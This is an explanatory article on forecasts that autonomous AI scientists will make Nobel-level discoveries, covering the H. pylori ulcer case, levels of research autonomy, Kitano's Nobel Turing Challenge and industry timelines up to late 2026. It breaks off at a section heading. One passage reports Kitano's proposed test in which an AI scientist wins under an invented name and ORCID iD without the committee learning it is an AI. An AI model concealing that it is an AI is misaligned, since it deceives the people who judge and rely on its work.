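# Forecasts that autonomous AI scientists will make Nobel-level discoveries

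## What a Nobel-level discovery by an AI scientist would mean

An AI scientist is a computer system meant to carry out research from question to conclusion, not only to help with single steps. A Nobel-level discovery is a finding that specialists judge comparable in importance to those that win Nobel Prizes, whether or not it wins one. As a rough standard, Bengt Nordén, a chemist who once chaired the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, says in Scientific American's October 2025 article *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* that a Nobel discovery has to be useful, have wide impact and lead to further understanding. Some researchers and company heads predict that AI scientists will make discoveries at this level, and the dates they give range from 2030 to 2050 or later. Other researchers expect AI to remain a tool that scientists use.

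### The stages of research in one discovery

In 2005 the pathologist Robin Warren and the physician Barry Marshall won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for showing that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most stomach and duodenal ulcers. For most of the twentieth century doctors had blamed stomach acid and treated ulcers by neutralising it, according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005). The discovery easily meets Nordén's standard. A short course of antibiotics now cures a disease that used to recur throughout patients' lives, and in 1994, as *Managing dangerous liaisons* recounts, the World Health Organization's cancer agency made *H. pylori* the first bacterium on its list of human carcinogens.

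The work began with a question that nobody had set. In June 1979 Warren was examining a routine biopsy of badly inflamed stomach lining and saw a thin blue line on its surface, which he took for bacteria. In his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter*, Warren (2005) recalls that his colleagues could not see them until he used a silver stain. They then doubted that the bacteria mattered and challenged him to find more cases. He looked for two years and found them in about a third of the stomach biopsies he examined. Medical schools taught that bacteria do not grow in the stomach, although others had seen these bacteria on and off for a hundred years and had mostly treated them as a curiosity.

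Anyone could have made the observation, and Warren's contribution was to think it worth pursuing. Scientists call this research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth the effort before the answer is known. Software that screened the same slides for cancer might well have flagged the bacteria. To match Warren, it would also have had to take up a problem outside its assigned job and keep working on it while specialists dismissed it. Ross King, whose group built some of the first robots to run their own experiments, is very optimistic in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King 2026), but he counts choosing important questions over merely tractable ones among the things people still do better.

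The next step was to explain the bacteria, which could have caused the inflammation or settled on tissue that was already inflamed. Most clinicians who accepted that the bacteria were there assumed they had settled afterwards, but Warren thought they had caused the inflammation. A machine would have to consider both explanations and work out how to test between them. Whether it could do so depends on its hypothesis space, the set of all hypotheses it could in principle consider. A 1979 program built to explain ulcers by acid, smoking and stress would never have arrived at infection, however closely it fitted those variables. A present-day language model can at least state the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers, but it would probably have given it too little weight because nearly every textbook ruled it out.

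Warren needed different samples to test the idea, because most biopsies came from tissue beside an ulcer, where the damage masked any effect of the bacteria. Marshall, a trainee who needed a research project, agreed in 1981 to send him tissue that looked healthy, and in 1982 the two studied 100 consecutive patients. They asked whether the organism was present in normal stomachs, whether it would grow in culture, whether it went with particular tissue damage, and how it related to symptoms and disease. The cultures failed at first because the hospital laboratory handled them like routine swabs, and its technicians threw out any plate that showed nothing unusual after 48 hours. Over the Easter weekend, an outbreak of resistant bacteria elsewhere in the hospital kept the technicians busy, so they left the plates in place, and on Tuesday the plates had small transparent colonies on them.

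That weekend is a good place to draw the line between automation and autonomy. In automation a machine carries out steps that people have specified. A robot that followed the 48-hour rule would have done the culture work faultlessly and thrown the discovery away every time. Autonomy means that a machine decides for itself what to do, up to and including which question to study. Even a little autonomy might have helped here: the microscope kept showing bacteria that the plates did not, and a system free to vary the incubation time would have had reason to try five days. (Warren and Marshall had not tried it either. They owed it to the holiday.)

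Of the 100 patients, 65 had gastritis, the inflammation Warren had started from, and it was strongly associated with the bacterium. But every patient with a duodenal ulcer also carried the bacterium, as did 80% of those with a gastric ulcer. Warren calls the results totally unexpected. Any statistics package could have computed these associations, but an AI scientist would also have to recognize that a study of a condition few doctors cared about had found the likely cause of one they treated every day.

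An association in 100 patients does not establish a cause. The claim still needed verification, which means establishing that a result is correct by proof, calculation, experiment or replication. In 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of about a billion of the organisms and had severe gastritis by the tenth day. *Helicobacter pylori* (Santos-Dutra, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) quotes his remark that he thought he was the only person in the world able to give informed consent to the risk. One case of gastritis did not show that the bacteria cause ulcers. In 1986 the group began a double-blind trial in which every patient received ulcer treatment plus either antibacterial drugs or a placebo. The doctors examined the patients repeatedly for twelve months and again after seven years. Where the drugs eradicated the bacteria, the active inflammation disappeared within weeks. The Nobel Assembly's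 *Press release* (2005) credits this kind of treatment study, together with volunteer and epidemiological studies, with settling the question of cause.

An AI scientist could have designed that trial, perhaps in an afternoon, but the trial would still have needed patients, hospitals, ethical approval and the seven years. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check a candidate answer immediately and at almost no cost.

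Finally, Warren and Marshall had to persuade their colleagues. The Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected their abstract. The editors of *The Lancet* wanted to publish the main paper but, by Warren's account, could find no reviewer who believed it. Martin Skirrow, who had chaired a conference where Marshall spoke, had the work repeated in his own laboratory with similar results and told the journal, which then published the paper unaltered. AI systems can already write papers, but without independent replication, a manuscript may rest on a run that nobody can reproduce or on one lucky result picked from many attempts. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about current systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*.

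### Degrees of autonomy

Few systems sit at either extreme, so King proposes six levels. Applied to the ulcer work, they come out roughly like this:

| Level | What the system decides | In the ulcer case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; it calculates on request | Computes the association Marshall asks for |
| 1 | How to do one bounded task | Counts bacteria on slides that Warren supplies |
| 2 | How to link several tasks, with people selecting and approving along the way | Reads old papers and suggests a culture study, which Marshall may or may not run |
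| 3 | Which experiment comes next, within a fixed question | Varies time, temperature and gases until the organism grows |
| 4 | Which subsidiary questions to pursue in a broad field | Studies stomach inflammation, finds the link to ulcers, designs the trial |
| 5 | Which problems matter, and what new concepts and methods they need | Sees the blue line and starts the whole programme |

Level 3 is what engineers call a closed loop, in which a system proposes a hypothesis, has it tested, and uses the result to choose the next test. The levels measure only how much people intervene. King points out that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery and a Level 5 system may produce trivial or wrong work.

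Researchers differ widely on what makes an AI system "autonomous." For Ding and colleagues, a system qualifies if it picks its own next action within a single stage of research, so a program that only generated ideas could count. Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, told Scientific American that to make its own discovery, an AI scientist would have to oversee the whole process, including deciding which questions to answer. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend judging the whole arrangement, including the people, because a robot that moves liquids by script adapts to nothing if a person selects the experiments, and an algorithm that is excellent at selecting experiments may need a person to carry out each one.

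### Language models and agents

Most of the systems in current forecasts rely on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and work through problems. By itself, such a model only produces text. An AI agent is a program that connects the model to tools and runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a literature search, a database and a way to run code. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes the agent as having a policy π that selects a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, … a_T, given a goal G and a set of tools. When a partly autonomous agent finishes the sequence, control returns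 to the scientist, who also supplied G.

An AI scientist can also use laboratory equipment as a tool. The model writes a protocol in a form that machines can execute, control software passes it to pipetting robots, incubators or measuring instruments, and the readings come back as data. Coscientist, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, plans and runs chemical reactions this way. Mistakes are more serious here than in work done only on a computer because, as King notes, a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce material or endanger someone.

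*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), an announcement from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes a system in a yeast laboratory that forms hypotheses, designs experiments and interprets the results. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, the system produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses, a language model turned experimental plans into machine instructions, and robots did much of the handling. But the researchers selected which hypotheses to test, set the boundaries of the work and did some of the physical tasks themselves, so the system was less autonomous than the announcement's title suggests, somewhere around Level 2 or 3 on King's scale.

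### Three forecasts

People who predict "a Nobel for AI" may mean that AI will contribute to a Nobel-level discovery. Others may mean that AI will make one autonomously, with no human choosing the question or steering the work, or that such work will win a prize.

Suppose that in 2034 a neurologist wonders why some people who carry a gene for Parkinson's disease never develop it. She asks an AI agent, which searches the literature and the available tissue data and returns forty possible explanations. She discards most of them as dull or impossible and keeps one, that a certain gut microbe breaks down a harmful protein. A robotic laboratory tests it and finds no effect. She suspects the test used the wrong strain and orders another round, which supports the explanation. Ten years later a treatment based on the finding halts the disease in a large trial, and specialists rank it with the best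 medicine of the century.

In this case, the first forecast has come true, since the decisive idea came from the agent. The second has not, because the neurologist chose the question, picked one idea out of forty and carried on after a negative result. The third would not come true even if she went on to win a Nobel Prize, because the prize would be for work that she directed. If a system made all three of those choices instead, the second forecast would come true as well. The third could still fail, because a committee may prefer other work and, under the present rules, only living people and organisations can win.

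The first two forecasts are hard to tell apart in practice. The Nobel Turing Challenge, which Hiroaki Kitano of Sony AI launched in 2016 with 2050 as its target date, calls for research done "fully or highly autonomously", and people can disagree about what counts as "highly". If the neurologist had approved each step without changing any, some would credit the discovery to the machine and others would not. People are already debating something like the first forecast. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released a new approach to quantum gravity on which he had worked extensively with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The project was his, whether or not the physics holds up. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) records reactions from admiration to "publicity stunt".

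The Nobel Prizes offer little guidance so far. The 2024 prizes in physics and chemistry went to people for creating AI methods, not to an AI for making a discovery. The six science laureates of 2026, listed in CityNews' *A list of this year’s Nobel Prize winners* (2026), are also all people. They won for switching brain cells with light, detecting neutrinos in Antarctic ice and making mirror-image molecules selectively.

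### The main views and what divides them

King, who helps organise Kitano's challenge, thinks AI will almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes and is unsure only about when. Sam Rodriques, chief executive of the research laboratory FutureHouse, expects a discovery worthy of a Nobel "by 2030 at the latest". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agrees with them that AI can accelerate science, but regards the idea of a machine doing Nobel-level work without human scientists as hype.

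Much of that disagreement is about what AI still lacks. King believes that machines can already do each component of science and that the remaining problem is integrating them, which is largely a matter of engineering. Kambhampati believes that models learn about the world only through the data people feed them, and that without direct experience they will struggle to ask fresh questions. If he is right, combining the existing parts better will not produce a scientist like Warren. Gil's position is between the two. She thinks an AI scientist is possible but wants far more work on systems that can evaluate and revise their own reasoning, and fears that enthusiasm for language models is displacing that work.

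The other assumption is about time. Rodriques says a breakthrough is most likely in new materials or in diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. In medicine, at least, faster thinking shortens only part of the work, as the ulcer trial showed. An AI system might find an effective treatment for Parkinson's in 2029, but trials would not yet have confirmed it in 2030.

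## The Nobel Turing Challenge

Hiroaki Kitano proposed the challenge, not yet under its present name, in an article for a Japanese AI journal in March 2016. Kitano is a systems biologist, which means he studies how the molecules in a living thing work together. He was also the founding president of RoboCup, a competition whose organisers want humanoid robots to beat the football World Cup champions by 2050. He set the same deadline for an AI system that makes discoveries at or above the level of the Nobel Prize. He expected the attempt to produce useful results long before anyone reached the goal, as RoboCup had. One RoboCup competitor later founded a warehouse-robot company that Amazon bought for about 80 billion yen. An English version of the article appears in *Proposals from Visionary Council* (Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues), a collection of suggestions for the Japanese government's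 Moonshot research programme.

Kitano wanted a machine to do science because he thought biologists could no longer keep up with their own literature. Life scientists publish more than a million papers a year. To map how the molecules in one signalling system interact, a team has to read and reconcile hundreds of papers by hand, sometimes more than a thousand. If three papers in a thousand contradict the rest, they may be mistaken or the start of something important, but few people will read all thousand and notice. Kitano compared scientific discovery to a cottage industry, still dependent on individual intuition and luck, and proposed to industrialise it.

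### The mission and the test of success

Five years later, *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) set out the full mission, which is to build AI scientists that can do research on their own, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. Kitano divides this into two goals. The first is an AI scientist that works highly autonomously and makes discoveries at scale. The second is one that also chooses strategically what to study, and can explain in papers and elsewhere why a result matters, how it reached the result and what might follow for society. A system that met only the first goal would still need a person to decide what was worth studying, as Robin Warren did with the bacteria in the stomach.

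Kitano uses the prize as a symbol because everyone understands roughly how good a Nobel-winning discovery is, and because the idea annoys and inspires people. He says the value lies in machines that discover things continuously, so a single lucky result would not be enough. He claims only that some of the machines' discoveries will be at this level, not that machines will make all the major discoveries.

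He nevertheless gives a practical test involving the prize, writing that the challenge is achieved "when the Nobel Prize committee is alerted for any confusion on potential recipients". He imagines a developer giving an AI scientist an invented name and an ORCID iD, the identification number that researchers attach to their publications. Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, shows that this could work, since people took Nakamoto's ideas seriously without ever learning who Nakamoto was. In his Moonshot proposal, Kitano went further and suggested aiming for the prize without anyone finding out that the discoverer was an AI, which he called the highest level of a Turing test. (In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.) An abstract for one of his talks, on the University of Oxford's *Professor Hiroaki Kitano*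 page, likewise describes a scenario in which the committee gives an award to an AI without noticing.

These versions differ on what the committee should know. Under the 2021 test, someone on the committee has to suspect that the scientist is an AI. Under the Moonshot version nobody may suspect it, so the world would learn of the success only when the developers disclosed it. Both tests measure how well an AI passes as human as well as how good its science is. An AI scientist that found a cure for Alzheimer's disease under its own name, with its developers answering questions at a press conference, would fail both because nobody would mistake it for a human. A skilled impersonator might pass with a discovery that people had largely steered. The 2016 article had rejected imitation as an aim, on the grounds that a machine only as good as a human researcher would not justify the investment.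 Kitano's simpler criterion, a discovery worthy of the prize, avoids these problems, although specialists then have to agree on what is worthy and on how much of the work the machine did.

### Discovery as search

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, argued that scientists are problem solvers. Kitano builds on this view to argue that AI could make Nobel-level discoveries. If Simon was right, making a discovery means defining a problem and then searching for a solution, and computers are good at searching. Kitano gives two Nobel-winning discoveries as examples.

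Shinya Yamanaka wanted to turn ordinary body cells back into something like embryonic stem cells, which can become any tissue. He searched biological databases for genes that might do this and narrowed them down to four by experiment. The resulting cells, called iPS cells, are now a basis for regenerative medicine. The case fits Simon's description well because the goal was clear from the start and the rest was search and optimisation.

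In the other example, a visiting researcher in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory accidentally used far too high a concentration of a chemical and produced a thin film. Shirakawa worked out how to make the film reliably, and with Alan MacDiarmid and Alan Heeger he found conditions under which it conducted electricity. Kitano treats the mistake as a random step outside the range that chemists normally searched. A machine that routinely tried concentrations a thousand times too high or too low would have gone outside that range by design.

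Shirakawa kept the film because he saw that the failed experiment was interesting. A machine that scored each run by how well it followed the recipe would have recorded a failure and started the next run, much as the hospital technicians in the ulcer case threw out their plates after 48 hours.

Kitano proposes that machines test as many hypotheses as they can, without judging in advance which are interesting. He calls this exploration-driven search, and it aims to maximise the chance of making a discovery of any size. Scientists today do what he calls value-driven search, in which they pick the question most likely to lead to a significant discovery. In 2016 he described his alternative as "asking all the questions". He argued that people need to ask the right question because they have limited time and careers to build, but a machine that asked every question would ask the right one among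 them. Biologists have already made a similar change in how they measure things. They once picked genes to study by intuition, and now they sequence whole genomes.

Kitano's best argument for working this way is that major discoveries can depend on minor ones. A discovery worth 100 points, for instance, might be possible only after two others worth 1 point each. A scientist who always chooses the most valuable next step will pass over those two for something worth 10 and never reach the big one. Kitano calls this the horizon problem. One example is CRISPR, the gene-editing method, which came out of basic research in areas that had seemed largely unrelated. The stomach bacteria are another example.

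This is a persuasive case for doing some dull research, with or without machines, but less so for doing all of it. Most results worth 1 point lead to little, and a machine can't predict which ones will lead further any more than a person can, so it needs enough resources to pursue a great many dead ends. Kitano accepts that resources are finite and calls how to sample the landscape one of the most important questions for research.

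He proposes a hypothesis dependency tree to connect small results to large ones. A biologist might want to explain some process in a cell, h₁, which could be explained by h₂ alone or by h₃ and h₄ together. Each of these depends in turn on molecular mechanisms: h₂ on h₅ and h₆, h₃ on h₆ and h₇, and h₄ on h₈. The machine works from the bottom up, using data from databases where they exist and running experiments where they do not. This can save a lot of effort, because if every mechanism is necessary and h₆ turns out to be false, then h₂ and h₃ both fail, neither explanation of h₁ holds, and the machine need not test h₅, h₇ or h₈ for this purpose. In the full scheme, each point on the tree holds a set of hypotheses instead of one. Some processes also depend on how an entire network of molecules behaves over time, and for those the machine would have to rebuild the network and study its dynamics.

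### Whether science is enough like Go

Kitano answers the objection that there are too many hypotheses by pointing out that experts once said the same about chess. The editors of a well-known 1963 book on AI wrote that brute-force computing through hard problems "just won't do", but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue used a great deal of computing to beat the world champion. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves, learned only by playing itself, and beat AlphaGo. Kitano takes this as evidence that a search free of human habits can find things that people miss.

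But AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero both ignored nearly every possible line of play. AlphaGo could do this because part of it, called a value network, was trained to estimate which player was winning from any given position. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games but still estimated who was winning. The two programs showed that a machine can learn good judgement about where to search. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a machine with research taste, but it does little to support the idea that a fast enough machine could do without taste by asking every question.

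Kitano lists three differences between science and games, all of which he thinks are manageable. The hypothesis space in science is open-ended and perhaps infinite, while the number of Go positions is huge but finite. Scientific knowledge is often vague or wrong, unlike the exact record of a game. Checking a hypothesis also usually takes an experiment, which is slow and expensive.

For the open-ended space, his proposal is to begin with hypotheses of a single form, namely that a certain molecular mechanism lies behind a certain biological process. This makes the space much easier to define, but not small. Yamanaka's own problem gives an idea of the numbers. Mammals have roughly 20,000 genes, and nobody knew beforehand how many it would take to reprogramme a cell. For a laboratory's capacity, take Genesis, a robot scientist for yeast research that Ross King's group has been building. In a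 talk abstract on OIST's *4th Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop* page, King says that when fully operational it will run 1,000 cycles of experiment a day. If a machine could test gene combinations in mammalian cells at that rate, trying all of them would take this long:

| Genes used together | Possible combinations | Time at 1,000 tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20 days |
| 2 | 200 million | 550 years |
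| 3 | 1.3 trillion | 3.6 million years |
| 4 | 6.7 quadrillion | 18 billion years |

Each extra gene multiplies the work by at least 5,000. A laboratory a million times faster would still need about 18,000 years for the last row, and the table leaves out doses, timing and cell types. Yamanaka's group started with 24 candidate genes. There are only 10,626 ways to choose four genes from 24, which the original imaginary laboratory could test in eleven days. The group needed far fewer tests because it put in all 24 at once and then left them out one at a time.

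Software can draw up a shortlist too, and Kitano says this kind of database search would suit an AI scientist. But a shortlist is a judgement about what is likely to matter, so the example supports a machine that searches selectively rather than one that explores without regard to value. Kitano partly concedes this in the 2016 article. He writes that generating hypotheses completely at random would be too inefficient, so the system needs some restriction, and choosing the restriction amounts to deciding what cannot happen in this world.

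To handle unreliable knowledge, he proposes storing scientific claims in a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements, that splits into two internally consistent versions whenever two publications contradict each other. Later data might eliminate one version, or show that each is right under different conditions, in which case they could merge again. This seems a sensible way to treat the three dissenting papers in a thousand, but every unresolved contradiction can double the number of versions, and twenty independent ones would give about a million. The machine can discard versions only by getting better data, so much of the work of dealing with bad papers would be running more experiments.

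The approach therefore depends on making experiments cheap. Kitano points to robots, microfluidic devices that handle tiny volumes of liquid, and software that selects the next test. In one project, a robotic system looked for the best way to grow retinal cells from iPS cells among 200 million possible combinations of settings. It succeeded using Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial based on the results so far. This is good evidence that a machine can search a very large space without testing most of it, at least when, as here, each result can be scored.

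Science as a whole has no score like the win or loss that ends a game of Go, and Kitano's list of three differences from Go omits this. He acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that there is no rigorous way to estimate a discovery's significance, and that citation counts may favour whatever is currently popular. An exploration-driven machine might produce one great finding among a million true but minor ones, and somebody would have to find it. Stefan Hell, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, says in Times Higher Education's *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* that a person will need to understand when the AI is right, confirm the finding in the laboratory and make sure the world knows why it is important. Kitano's second goal gives that job to the machine, but his search argument does not explain how the machine would do it. In the yeast laboratory at Chalmers, people still chose which hypotheses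 to test.

### From tool to autonomous laboratory

Kitano expects automation to come before autonomy. When he wrote, most scientists used AI as a tool for isolated jobs such as classifying images. At the next stage, software that generates hypotheses works with robots on complex but predefined tasks. He places the early robot scientists Adam and Eve at this stage and calls them highly automated but not autonomous, because people had designed both the problem and the process in detail. Adam would probably reach Level 3 of King's six proposed levels of autonomy, since it chose its next experiments within a fixed question. The two descriptions largely agree on what such a machine can do, but Kitano uses "autonomous" more strictly than King.

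Engineers would then connect all the equipment in a laboratory so that software could direct the instruments and the flow of data and materials. This would lead to a semi-autonomous stage, in which a person decides what to investigate and the machine decides how. For example, Kitano suggests asking the machine to find a set of protocols that turns one specified type of cell into another. The machine would choose the starting cells, the interventions and the analysis. An instruction such as "cure cancer" would be too abstract, at least early on.

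In the last stage, the machine also decides what to investigate. It might break a very broad goal into possible routes, or build outward from discoveries it has already made. The Moonshot proposal suggests that a scientist's interests come from experience, so a group of AI scientists with different research histories might find better questions than a single system that had read everything. But Kitano says the mechanism for autonomous choice is "yet to be seen", and he calls the move from automated to autonomous systems one of the hardest parts of the initiative.

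Kitano is more confident about the laboratory work. He cites an analysis of 1,628 papers which found that commercially available robots could automate 86–89% of the experimental protocols, and he concludes that progress could be quick at first. Even if that figure is right, it applies to individual protocols rather than whole projects. If a project needed ten different protocols, and each independently had an 86–89% chance of being automatable, the chance that robots could do the entire project would be only 22–31%. The true share might be higher because protocols are not independent, and a laboratory that can automate one kind of cell culture can probably automate others. It would be lower if the analysis counted a paper whenever robots could do just one of its methods. Kitano does say that integrating the different processes will be a large part of the work.

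By early 2024 there were around a hundred robot scientists in the world, according to King's estimate on OIST's page. He saw two major limitations in most of them. Their builders wanted to optimise a product rather than improve a scientific theory, and there was no conclusive evidence that the systems saved time or money compared with human researchers. He expected Genesis to be a hundred times more efficient than people.

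The need for funding may also steer AI scientists away from the kind of research Kitano most wants. Large-scale experiments are expensive, so he expects institutions to monitor their AI scientists and investors to favour work with a high return. He therefore sees two roles for AI scientists, a problem solver that serves its owners' priorities and an explorer that investigates areas that seem to have little value. He thinks the real value lies with the explorer, but that is the role owners have the least reason to fund. King is more hopeful in Chalmers' *Nobel laureates and AI experts come together to shape the future*, where he says AI could open up pharmaceutical research that nobody has prioritised because it was not cost-effective. He would be right if experiments became cheap enough.

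### The people behind it

The challenge looks more like a loose network than a single project. Kitano suggests organising it as "virtual big science", with many institutions collaborating remotely. He credits King and Yolanda Gil with helping him start it, and acknowledges a grant from the US Office of Naval Research Global to the Alan Turing Institute in Britain.

Its most prominent meeting took place in October 2023 at Rånäs Castle, near Stockholm. According to WASP, the Swedish research programme on AI and autonomous systems that hosted it, the organisers were King, Kitano, the chemist Rocío Mercado and Bengt Nordén, the former Nobel committee chair. The guest list included the chemistry laureates Hell and Arieh Warshel, as well as Edward Feigenbaum, an AI pioneer who co-edited the 1963 book that had dismissed brute force. The agenda had two sessions on ethics and others on a research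 roadmap, a proposed "Nobel-Turing Federation" and funding from Sweden and the EU, the United States and Japan.

Afterwards four people signed *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science* (King, Kitano and colleagues). It expresses the belief that even Nobel-worthy achievements can be fully automated by 2050, and it commits its signatories to transparency, oversight and safeguards against misuse. "Fully automated" is stronger than "highly autonomous", the phrase in Kitano's paper, and the declaration offers no evidence for the date.

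The fourth workshop took place in Tokyo in February 2024, with speakers from Google DeepMind, IBM, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and several universities. A manga artist who writes about a society full of AI also spoke. Scientific American reports that participants at meetings like these discuss whether an AI scientist would need artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly the knowledge and adaptability of a person, and whether it would make discoveries the way people do. They also discuss the legal and ethical consequences, and how to fund a prize for AI scientists.

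Recent activity has been more practical. In March 2025 researchers from India and Japan met in Tokyo for a workshop under the challenge's name. The Systems Biology Institute's *Bridging Excellence in AI Science* page lists talks on cancer care, gene-expression data, extracting information from papers and optimising experiments automatically. One speaker, the head of a company that sells AI tools to researchers, called his talk "Researchers Break Ground, AI Is Just the Shovel". Most of this work would help build an automated laboratory, and little of it deals with how a machine might choose its own questions. Academic Jobs' *Indo-Japan AI for Science* reports that a paper drawing lessons from the workshop appeared in *npj Systems Biology and Applications* in April 2026. Kitano was that journal's editor-in-chief when it published his 2021 paper, though he took no part in reviewing or accepting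 it.

In October 2025, King told Scientific American that "the question is if it will take 50 years or 10", which puts the date between 2035 and 2075. That range is much wider than the declaration he had signed two years earlier might suggest. He added that language models do not understand the human world well and do not even know that they are doing science. The year 2050 falls within his range, but nobody seems to have derived it from a measured trend. In the Moonshot proposal, Kitano explains that he named a year because a deadline makes it easier to set milestones.

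## The view that autonomous AI scientists are only years away

Many people who build AI systems now see Kitano's date of 2050 as distant. Several have published their own dates, most of them before 2031. They do not all predict the same thing, and some expect much more human involvement than others. The last column gives the status of each forecast in December 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | By when | What the machine does alone | Result so far |
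|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, October 2024 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel winner in most fields | Possibly 2026 | Days or weeks of work on a task | Says only "could", so cannot fail |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | The same | Late 2026 or early 2027 | The same | Still open, looks unlikely |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, April 2025 | AI that thinks up important scientific conjectures | 2030–2035 | Finds the question as well as the answer | Not due |
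| Sam Altman, OpenAI, June 2025 | Agents begin to help discover new knowledge | About a year later | Unclear | Met, at a low standard |
| Sam Rodriques, FutureHouse, October 2025 | A discovery worthy of a Nobel | 2030 "at the latest" | Possibly everything | Not due |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An AI research "intern" | September 2026 | Defined tasks, under direction | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
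| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Most of a project, under supervision | Not due |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "Very small" discoveries, then "more significant" ones | 2026, then 2028 and beyond | Unspecified | First part met, at a low standard |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | Possibly 2027–2028 | Days or weeks of work on a task | Not due |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic, May 2026 | AI "highly relevant" to advancing biology | November 2026 | Unspecified | Too vague to grade |
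| Clark, May 2026 | A discovery that later wins a Nobel | April 2027 | Works in a team with people | Not due |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude can "run the work" of life-science research | Already | Analysis, but not laboratory work | Partly true |
| Altman, autumn 2026 | A machine for discovery is closer than he expected | No date | Unspecified | Cannot be graded |

### What the forecasters expect

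Rodriques comes closest to predicting a Nobel-level discovery by an AI scientist. He told Scientific American that AI is entering science in three waves. In the current wave, scientists use it as an assistant for particular tasks. In the next, AI gets better at developing and evaluating its own hypotheses by searching the literature and analysing data. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, has a system that already does a little of this. His group gave it a published paper and the accompanying RNA data, and it found that certain immune cells in people with COVID-19 are more likely to swell up as they die, an idea the paper had not explored. In the final wave, models generate their own research questions, then design and perform experiments with no human involved. Rodriques considers this wave inevitable, and FutureHouse is trying to build such models.

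It is less clear whether the discovery he expects by 2030 needs the final wave. A system like Zou's might find the cause of Alzheimer's disease in data people had already collected, while investigating a question they had already asked. Specialists could well call that worthy of a Nobel, but the system would have contributed to the discovery rather than made it autonomously.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forecasts a level of ability rather than a discovery. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and controlling laboratory equipment. Such a model could work by itself for days or weeks, and its developers could run millions of copies, each thinking at roughly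 10 to 100 times human speed.

A system could meet this high standard without making a Nobel-level discovery. Only a handful of people have won two Nobel Prizes in science, so even a laureate's ability is rarely enough to make another such discovery on demand. Amodei also describes a system that people give tasks to and that asks for clarification as a good employee would. He does not require it to choose its own research questions. The ulcer discovery began with such a choice, when Robin Warren decided to investigate the blue line.

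Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI slipped by about a year in fifteen months. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he thought it "could come as early as 2026". In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 and cited the essay in support, although the essay had said only that an early date was possible. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further out, with a "very strong chance" of arriving in the next few years.

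Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is the only forecaster here to name a month for a Nobel-level discovery. In a lecture at Oxford, which he published in his newsletter, *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he predicted that in April 2027 a team of humans and an AI system will make a discovery that will "subsequently get a Nobel Prize". Some accounts of the lecture misstate this prediction. For example, an audience member, softanimalsiyer (2026), wrote in *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* that the team would win the prize that April, but the committees announce winners in October. Clark doesn't specify how much the AI will contribute, so it could supply the decisive idea or just clean up the data. Even if he is right, the prize that would confirm it may not come for decades.

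OpenAI has been more careful about discoveries. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, though it said it could be wrong. OpenAI also aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028 to do research on AI itself. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the system would work under human supervision. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has a more ambitious vision of "a whole research lab in a data center", according to Velikov's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

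Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tends to make vaguer forecasts. At a conference in June 2025, he said it was "not so far away" that a biotech company could tell a model to work on curing a disease (BigDATAwire, 2025). In autumn 2026 he said that a machine for scientific discovery was closer than he had expected (Buntz, *Sam Altman says a machine for scientific discovery is closer*). He has also been more modest, saying he expected the next class of models to help people make the most important discovery of their careers, but "maybe not win a Nobel Prize on its own" (gentic.news, *Altman Predicts Next-Gen AI Will Enable 'Career-Defining' Scientific Discoveries*).

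Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, gives one of the longest timelines among these forecasts. He said on *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that in five to ten years AI might be able to come up with an important scientific conjecture as well as solve one. His forecast is the most explicit of the group about research taste.

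### The argument for a short timeline

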